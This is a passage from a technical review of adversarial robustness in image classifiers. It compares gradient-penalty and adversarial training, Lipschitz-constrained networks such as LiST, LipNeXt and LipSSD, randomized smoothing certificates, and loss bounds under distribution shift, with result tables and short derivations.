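Qin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All used the same Wide ResNet with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU given by log(1 + eˣ). The strongest attack tries each wrong class in turn.

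| Training | Clean | Weaker 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack but third under the strongest. It loses 8.2 points between the two attacks, while LLR loses 3.6 and TRADES loses 2.5, so LLR isn't the only method with a small drop.

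On ImageNet with a ResNet-152, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. LLR needed two search steps instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The scores come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain the 7.3-point gap in accuracy under attack. At 16/255 both methods failed, with about 6% accuracy under attack, and LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

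Like adversarial training, LLR evaluates the loss at perturbed images from the whole perturbation budget, so it tests more than smoothness at the data. Its cleanest evidence comes from a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment that compared two methods with the same budget and two search steps each, differing only in the quantity being maximised. Training on attacked images gave 0% robust accuracy, while penalising γ alone gave 44.5%.

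Even that experiment doesn't separate curvature from slope, because a loss that is nearly linear around a correctly classified image must also be nearly flat there. Qin and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy the change predicted by the slope is at most √(2(γ + e)/p), where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation. With p = 0.9 and a negligible e, lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 0.47 to 0.15.

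### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

By the early 2020s, most researchers regarded plain gradient penalties as inferior to adversarial training, especially on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, revived them with a simple formula:

0.8 × loss(x, y) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₁.

The budget ε is 4/255, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's input pixels. Multiplying ε/σ by the L1 norm of the input gradient gives a linear estimate of how much an L∞ attacker can raise the loss. The penalty isn't squared, and training uses double backpropagation and no perturbed images.

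They used a Swin Transformer, an image network that processes a picture in small windows and relates their contents to one another. Each run started from the same kind of pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs. The adversarial baseline followed the best published ImageNet recipe of the time, with three PGD steps. AutoAttack then gave these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Network passes per batch |
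|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 8 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time. Both methods lower clean accuracy by six to seven points. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points. The comparison at the two smaller budgets, where the methods nearly tie, somewhat favours the penalty, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline for 4/255. The baseline might do better at 1/255 if trained for that budget.

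One-step adversarial training needs even less compute, at four passes by the same count, but it failed during the long training run. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and less than 10% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not fail in this way.

Several checks gave evidence against gradient masking. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's attacks lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the allowed perturbation grew. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, but 54% when the same attack used its own gradients. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on the variety of attacks within AutoAttack and didn't design a new one for this defence.

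On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet trained with the penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 69.8% for adversarial training, but 69.8% is low for that method. A similar adversarially trained network had 79.4% clean accuracy in the CURE experiments, so the penalty's advantage in clean accuracy may come from a weak baseline.

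Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating smoothness. The data, the architecture and most of the training recipe are the same, with small differences in learning rate and batch size. But it doesn't separate slope from curvature, because penalising only the gradient also reduced the average norm of the input Hessian from about a million to 0.79. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.75, and the average L2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both robust networks.

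By these averages the two robust networks are equally smooth, yet one is 4.5 points more robust. They differ a short way from the image, where the slope and curvature of the penalised network rise above those of the adversarially trained one along the path of a five-step attack. The penalised network's loss is lower very close to the image but higher further out. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalty overfits to clean images. It controls the slope only at those images, while adversarial training lowers the loss throughout the perturbation budget. Measuring smoothness only at test images would therefore not have revealed the difference between the networks.

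### Why ReLU defeats the penalty

The same penalty had disappointed earlier researchers, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, two functions that resemble ReLU but bend gradually near zero. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version on ImageNet for 50 epochs. These are the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

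| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU adds 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training.

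A slope penalty can miss a steep rise in the loss close to a training input, as an example with a single unit shows. The unit's output is φ(10(x − t)) with threshold t = 0.1, the loss rises with this output, and the training input is x = 0. If φ is ReLU, the unit is off at x = 0, so its slope there is zero and it adds nothing to the penalty, even though the slope jumps to 10 at x = 0.1. Moving the threshold slightly leaves the slope at x = 0 unchanged, so the penalty does not make gradient descent move the jump further from the input.

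With softplus, the slope at x = 0 is already 2.7 and raising t lowers it at a rate of about 20 per unit, so the penalty pushes the steep region away from x = 0. But in a ReLU network, the penalty can act on the slope only through the weights of active units and the network's confidence. It may have shrunk weights that the classifier needs, which would explain why clean accuracy also collapsed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note more generally that a ReLU network's gradient isn't differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty containing it isn't guaranteed to work.

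Some smoothness penalties work without a smooth activation. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and still reached 41.3% at 8/255. Their finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, so it can detect a jump in slope between them, which an exact gradient at one point can't. The two studies also differ in dataset, architecture and penalty strength, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, even with smooth activations, training failed at the required penalty strength unless they used a small initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

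### Where the gradient points

Unlike those of ordinary networks, the input gradients of robust networks are large along the edges of objects, where brightness changes quickly, and small in flat areas. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was about −0.44 for the ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones.

To find out whether this pattern contributes to robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to have it. They computed an edge map of each image and rewarded a high cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of a likely class's logit. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the new term does not reward a smaller gradient. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

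The result depends on which gradient the training aligns. Training didn't converge when it used the gradient of the loss instead of the logit. When it used absolute values, the gradient's size followed the edges but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The resulting network wasn't robust, so it isn't enough for the gradient to look like the image.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness. Another explanation is that the edge term smooths the margin indirectly, by aligning the logit gradients of several likely classes with the same edge map. The margin is the difference between two logits, so aligned gradients partly cancel. If two logit gradients each have length 10, the slope of the margin is 14.1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when their cosine similarity is 0.98. Measuring the slope of the margin in the edge-trained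 network would help decide between the two explanations.

### Adversarial training as the benchmark

In September 2024, adversarial training still held the best ImageNet results that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues knew of. They evaluated public networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust image classifiers, on 10,000 validation images with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Adversarially trained network | Clean | Attacked | Clean accuracy of the ordinary version |
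|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 76.4% |
| Swin Transformer, base size | 76.9% | 56.2% | 84.8% |
| Swin Transformer, large | 78.5% | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Robust accuracy differs by almost 25 points between the ResNet-50 and the larger Swin Transformer, more than five times the gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training on one architecture. The networks also differ in training recipe, so architecture doesn't account for the whole difference. But if a penalised network beats an older adversarially trained one, the architecture may be the reason, so only comparisons on the same network are evidence about smoothness.

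The gradient penalty adds little to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained Swin Transformer for one epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.6%. One epoch is a short trial, but the result is consistent with the slope and curvature measurements, in which adversarial training alone made the network as smooth at the test images as the penalty did.

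## Networks and classifiers with a guaranteed bound

A smoothness penalty lowers the slope of the loss around the training images but gives no guarantee for new ones. Researchers therefore have to test penalised networks with attacks, and those attacks are often too weak. Khan and colleagues recount that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case. In eight cases it was more than 30 points lower.

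Guaranteeing a level of smoothness in advance makes it possible to prove a bound on robustness. A Lipschitz network does this with layers that can't amplify a change in their input by more than a set factor. Randomized smoothing builds a smooth classifier from any network, however rough, by taking a vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

### Layers that can't stretch a change

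A linear layer stretches vectors, in the L2 norm, by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix W. Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, estimates this value and divides W by it. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a network of such layers and ReLUs has a product bound of 1.

This bound is valid, but it can leave the network much flatter than it needs to be. If a layer has singular values of 4, 1 and 0.4, dividing by 4 turns them into 1, 0.25 and 0.1. A change scaled by 0.25 in each of ten successive layers shrinks to about a millionth of its size. Useful differences between pictures also shrink, which makes large margins hard to produce. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detectors, credits Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) with pointing out this problem.

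An orthogonal layer's matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so its singular values all equal 1. The layer only rotates or reflects its input, so any change to the input keeps its length. The product bound is therefore exact for a chain of such layers.

An ordinary gradient step would make W lose its orthogonality. One common repair, the Björck iteration, first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1 and then repeats

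M ← (3/2) M − (1/2) M Mᵀ M.

Each pass of the iteration turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For convolutions, the full matrix is too large for this, so Lébé and colleagues apply the iteration to the much smaller kernel and rescale the result to keep the bound valid.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) kept the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal during training. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups found ways to build convolutions that are orthogonal by construction. Others designed layers with a provable bound that are not exactly orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note that three of these designs end up nearly orthogonal after training, which suggests that preserving length is useful for the task as well as for proving the bound.

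A single bound can also cover several layers. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) write the Lipschitz condition for a block of layers as a condition on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. They factor this matrix and choose weights that satisfy the condition automatically. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over an earlier design on 121 tabular data sets, but this comparison doesn't measure how well the method works on images.

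### Why ReLU wastes part of the bound

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it removes any change to the input of a unit that stays inactive. Suppose two units have inputs of 1 and −2, and a perturbation changes these by 0.3 and −0.4. The change has length 0.5 before the ReLUs and 0.3 after them, because the second unit's output stays at zero. If ReLUs remove half of a change's squared length at every layer, only 1/32 of its length is left after ten layers. The certificate must still use a constant of 1 for each ReLU layer, so it underestimates the safe radius.

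The sorting unit described earlier, known as MinMax or GroupSort, avoids this loss. It only reorders the two numbers, so a small change to them keeps its full length in the output. A network of orthogonal layers and sorting units can therefore have a slope close to its bound almost everywhere.

Other activations do the same. Hu and colleagues take the absolute value of some channels and leave the rest unchanged. They prove that sorting channels in pairs is equivalent to rotating the channels, taking the absolute value of half of them and rotating back. The choice between these activations made little difference to their network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 84.4% with sorting and 85.0% with absolute values on three quarters of the channels.

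### LiST and the choice of constant

The choice of L before training affects a network's certified radii because L determines which margins the loss rewards. Rescaling the network after training leaves the radii unchanged. A low L, like the low temperature τ discussed earlier, favours large margins on most pictures over classifying every picture correctly.

Chiron and colleagues also require a minimum margin, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did, by subtracting an offset ξ from the correct class's logit during training. With ξ = 3 and L = 16, a margin of exactly 3 certifies a radius of 3/(√2 · 16), or about 0.13.

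They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 made of orthogonal convolutions and sorting units. Batch normalization can stretch its input, so they replaced it with subtracting the mean. A ResNet normally adds a layer's input to its output, which could double the slope, so they used a weighted average of the two instead. Each of the 18 layers could stretch its input by at most a factor of L^(1/18), which is 1.21 for L = 32.

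The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. AutoAttack perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, while certified accuracy is for a smaller limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. The calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Certified at 0.14 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 | 23.02 |
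| L = 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 | 13.46 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 | 3.21 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 | 1.60 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 | 5.51 |
| Unconstrained | 92.95 | 0.28 | none | 4.72 |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | 61.88 | none | 7.67 |

Loosening the bound from L = 1, the tightest, to L = 4 raises accuracy under attack by more than four points and certified accuracy by more than six. A larger share of correct predictions survives the attack when the bound is tighter (75% at L = 1, 66% at L = 4 and 37% at L = 128). But the network with L = 1 gets 37% of the pictures wrong before any attack, so it starts with fewer correct predictions.

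Adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as the network with L = 32, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 20 points higher. It also needed only 200 epochs, while the Lipschitz networks trained for about 2,200. However, it has no certificate, so a better attack could lower its 61.88% accuracy under attack, whereas no attack within 0.14 can reduce the L = 4 network's accuracy below 62.12%.

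Certificates become much less informative as L grows. At L = 128, 32.76% of the pictures survive AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5, but only 0.77% have a certificate at 0.14. Most of the uncertified pictures are probably safe at 0.14, since AutoAttack couldn't break many of them at more than three times that distance. Certifying 0.14 at L = 128 requires a margin of 25.6, and cross-entropy provides almost no incentive for margins that large, because with two classes the loss is already down to 0.002 at a margin of 6.4, the margin required at L = 32.

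### Using calibration to set the constant

Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) adjusts L during training so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. At L = 1, the logits are too small and the network is underconfident by 23 points, while at L = 128 it is overconfident. After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its bound tightens. From starting values of L between 0.01 and 10, training converged to final values with a spread of less than 3%.

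On CIFAR-10 this constant was about 34.7. The network had the lowest calibration error in the comparison, 0.79%. Its accuracy was 86.59% on clean images and 43.29% under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy was 34.52%. Certified accuracy may vary more than the reported standard deviation of 1.76 points suggests, since a run with the same L elsewhere in the study reached only 25.8%.

The calibrated constant is not the most robust one, because L = 4 certifies far more pictures. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this and use the offset ξ to favour robustness. With ξ = 3, LiST had 76.93% clean accuracy, 53.04% accuracy under attack and 63.06% certified accuracy, with a calibration error of 1.17%. This is slightly more robust and slightly less accurate than L = 4. Temperature scaling after training could also calibrate the fixed-L networks without changing their robustness, so LiST's main practical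 benefit is avoiding a search over L.

The right constant depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 training pictures instead of 50,000, LiST settled at L = 15.7. Clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%, but accuracy under attack barely changed, from 41.5% to 41.1%. Clean accuracy was much lower on harder data sets. LiST had 57.3% clean and 10.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 42.8% clean and 12.9% certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. These results come from single runs.

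### LipNeXt and scale

Lipschitz networks have long performed poorly on large data sets, and most have had no more than about 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has up to 2 billion. To make training at this size practical, they changed how it updates the orthogonal matrices. Each step multiplies a matrix W by a small rotation, instead of updating W freely and then making it orthogonal again. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, exp(A), which is slow to compute, so for small steps they replace it with I + A + A²/2 or a few more terms of the same series.

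This shortcut matters for the certificate because the proof assumes every layer has a constant of exactly 1. In two dimensions, using the shortcut to rotate by 0.03 radians lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Without correction, after 100,000 such steps the matrix would stretch vectors by 1%, and 32 such matrices in a row would stretch them by 38%. Hu and colleagues therefore reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

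They also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some channels by one position up, down, left or right. They justify this with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and may flip its sign.

The proof has a gap, and the claim fails for very wide kernels. For example, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves every length even though it has four non-zero entries. The theorem holds for the small kernels that networks normally use. A kernel that preserves length must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel had two or more non-zero entries, some shift would line up exactly one pair of them, and the dot product would equal the product of that pair, which isn't zero.

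Two sets of networks, trained separately for L2 budgets of 0.14 and 1, gave these results on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | Clean (trained for 0.14) | Certified at 0.14 | Clean (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
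| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report a lead of eight points at the larger budget and three at the smaller one. At the smaller budget, however, BRONet trained with additional images from a generative model comes within half a point of the larger LipNeXt. LipNeXt used no such images on ImageNet, but it has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is still about 19 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the RobustBench comparison, a far smaller network.

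Larger models keep improving. On 400 ImageNet classes with a budget of 1, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This takes about 16 times as many parameters. Adding layers helps less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.8% with 128.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network mainly improves clean accuracy. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, had 92.7% clean accuracy, close to the unconstrained ResNet-18 in the LiST comparison. It certified 81.7% of test images at a budget of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. The 68-million-parameter BRO network, also trained with generated images, had 87.2% clean accuracy and certified 78.3% and 54.5% at the same budgets. The larger network is therefore 5.5 points more accurate on clean images but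 only 1.3 points better at 0.42.

At 92.7%, a certified network can match an ordinary one on this data set, but without the constraint, a network of the same size trained on the same data might well do better. Without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting.

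### Detecting objects and labelling pixels

An object detector must find and label every object in a picture, so an attacker can make objects vanish, add false ones or change their labels. Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD from the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), a network that predicts all boxes and labels in one pass. They made its convolutions and classification output Lipschitz, but left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained. LipSSD therefore has no certificate, and all the evidence on its robustness comes from testing it against attacks. A second version, SLipSSD, allows a larger Lipschitz constant.

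They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The attack in the last column tries to make objects vanish:

| Data set and L2 budget | Detector | Clean mAP | Attack on class labels | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 everyday classes), 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
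| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI (street scenes), 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD (runways), 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

The drop in clean performance depends heavily on the task. LipSSD loses 22 points on Pascal VOC but at most three on the other two data sets, which have fewer classes. On KITTI, SLipSSD more than doubles performance under both attacks without lowering clean performance. However, the attacks can make only very small changes for images of this size. A KITTI input has about 3 million values, so an L2 change of 1 alters each by only about a seventh of a brightness step on average.

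Adversarial training again gives more robustness at similar clean performance. On Pascal VOC with an attack budget of 5, an adversarially trained SSD scored 64.1 mAP on clean images and 33.1 under the vanishing attack, while SLipSSD without adversarial training scored 65.1 and 7.3.

Combining the constraint with adversarial training gave a clean mAP of 61.2 and 34.7 under the vanishing attack. The combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone against the two attacks used in training, but better against the other four, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. This is the study's best evidence for the constraint, since real attackers won't restrict themselves to the attacks used in training.

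A Lipschitz bound gives a certificate for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use the fact that an attacker has one budget for all pixels. If Rᵢ is the certified radius of pixel i on its own, an L2 attacker with budget ε can change the labels of a set of pixels only if their squared radii add up to at most ε². Sorting the pixels by radius and counting from the smallest until the budget runs out therefore gives the worst case.

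Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and ε is 0.55. Every radius is smaller than ε, so the separate certificates protect none of the pixels. But the squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.25, and adding a third square raises the total to 0.50, above the limit of ε² ≈ 0.30. At least two of the four pixels therefore keep their labels. Massena and colleagues certify a street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, which they report is about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

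### How randomized smoothing gives a certificate

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let p(x) be the probability that f then predicts class A. If p(x) is above ½, the smoothed classifier predicts A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no L2 change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p(x))

alters this prediction. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, rely on a later proof that uses Lipschitz continuity. Its main steps are these:

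1. Write the noise as σZ, where Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. If x moves in the direction of a unit vector u, p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of u·Z, counting the cases where f doesn't predict A as zero.
2. The number u·Z is also standard normal. Since f predicts A with probability p, the average is largest if f does so exactly when u·Z is in its top fraction p. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
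3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two shows that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.
4. A change δ therefore lowers Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. While ‖δ‖ is below R, this quantity stays above 0, so p stays above ½ and A still wins.

Since φ never exceeds 0.4, the vote share p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ, however steep f is.

The two-feature classifier from earlier can be used to check the formula. The input (2, 1) lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the noise leaves the input on the right side with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or 97.7%. The certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the true distance. The formula is exact for any linear classifier with two classes.

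### Estimating the vote share

For a deep network nobody can compute p exactly, so the method classifies many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit for p. Even if all copies vote for A, the limit stays below 1. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error, a unanimous vote gives these radii:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
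| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using ten times as many copies adds only 0.3 to 0.5 to the radius. Hu and colleagues criticise the amount of computation required, which has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer. They also object that a certificate can be wrong by chance, and consider even an error rate below 0.1% too high for security-critical uses. However, the user can choose the error rate, and lowering it to one in a million reduces the radius only slightly when there are many copies. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius falls from 1.91 to about 1.82.

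### The cost in accuracy

Randomized smoothing needs a network that can recognise very noisy pictures. To certify a radius of 1 or 2 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it adds noise with a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, to each picture. Ordinary networks fail at this. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 0.5, earlier smoothing methods certified only 10% to 13% of pictures, about the rate of guessing, when the network was trained without noise. Training on noisy pictures raised this to between 56% and 70%.

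More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Its best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. The latter is about 15 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the same radius. Billion-parameter Lipschitz networks therefore still have lower certified accuracy than smoothed networks at large L2 radii, although the Lipschitz certificates are exact and much faster to compute.

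No single noise level suits every picture. An easy picture might have a vote share of 0.9999 at σ = 0.25 and 0.95 at σ = 1, so raising the noise increases its radius from 0.93 to 1.64. A harder picture might have a share of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 0.45 at σ = 1, so the same change eliminates its radius of 0.41.

Sun and colleagues therefore let the noise level, σ, depend on the picture. The proof still works if σ is constant within the certified radius, so they use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label. The first has to certify that nearby pictures would get the same σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, compared with earlier variable-noise methods. These gains are relative, so an increase from 50% to 60% would count as 20%. Prediction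 takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

### Limits in high dimension

The certified L2 radius doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, but an L∞ certificate derived from it does. Changing each of d values by ε produces a change of L2 length ε√d. For a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, d is about 150,000, so certifying the usual ε of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6. Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise this strong would hide most of the picture.

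Changing the noise doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of distributions that add noise to each pixel independently, the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Adversarial training has no such limit. The networks described earlier kept more than half of their accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, but there is no proof that they would do so under every attack.

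### Denoising and faster certificates

Much of the recent progress comes from removing the noise before classification. In denoised smoothing, a separate model cleans each noisy copy and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because the two models together serve as f. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise, as the denoiser. They reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49%. Sun and colleagues build on the same technique.

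*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* aims to use fewer noisy copies by replacing the network near each input with a linear approximation and calculating how noise would spread through it. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. But the approximation is exact only if the network is linear over the whole range of the noise. Standard smoothing does not assume this, so the faster certificates are equally trustworthy only if they account for the approximation error.

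## Smoothness under distribution shift

Each certificate in the last section covers one picture and small changes to it. A new camera or fog changes every picture, usually by far more than a certified radius. The relevant measure is then the average accuracy or loss over the new pictures. Smoothness limits how far the average loss can rise, but the limit is too loose to be useful for most real shifts. In experiments, smoother networks do better on noisy and blurred pictures but worse on foggy ones, and their robustness to attacks hardly predicts how well they do on new photographs.

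### How far the average loss can rise

Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz in the image for every fixed label. Pair each image x from the old distribution with an image x′ from the new one that has the same correct label y.

1. For each pair, loss(x′, y) ≤ loss(x, y) + L‖x′ − x‖.
2. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average loss rises by at most L times the average distance within a pair.
3. This holds for every such pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions, so

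average new loss − average old loss ≤ L · W.

The standard benchmark CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that the average L2 distance between an original image and its corrupted version ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. Since every corrupted image can be paired with its original, W is at most the average distance in each case.

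If a network has an average loss of 0.05 and L = 0.2, its average loss under the mildest blur is at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.136. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most 20% of the predictions can be wrong. Under the strongest brightening, the bound is 2.64, which is useless because a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.30.

Real networks can have a much steeper loss than this one. Cross-entropy can change by up to √2 per unit of change in the logits, so the loss of the network that Chiron and colleagues trained at L = 4 has a slope of at most 5.7. At that slope, even the mildest blur could raise the loss by 2.4.

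The bound also has gaps that a smaller L wouldn't close:

- The labelling rule may change. If one hospital labels suspected pneumonia as pneumonia and another labels only confirmed cases, the same X-ray can have two labels. The pictures haven't moved at all, but the loss changes.
- The mix of classes may change. A classifier that always gives class A a probability of 99% has L = 0. If the share of A falls from 90% to 10%, its average loss rises from 0.47 to about 4.1, even though the pictures within each class look the same as before. Pairing pictures by label is impossible in this case.
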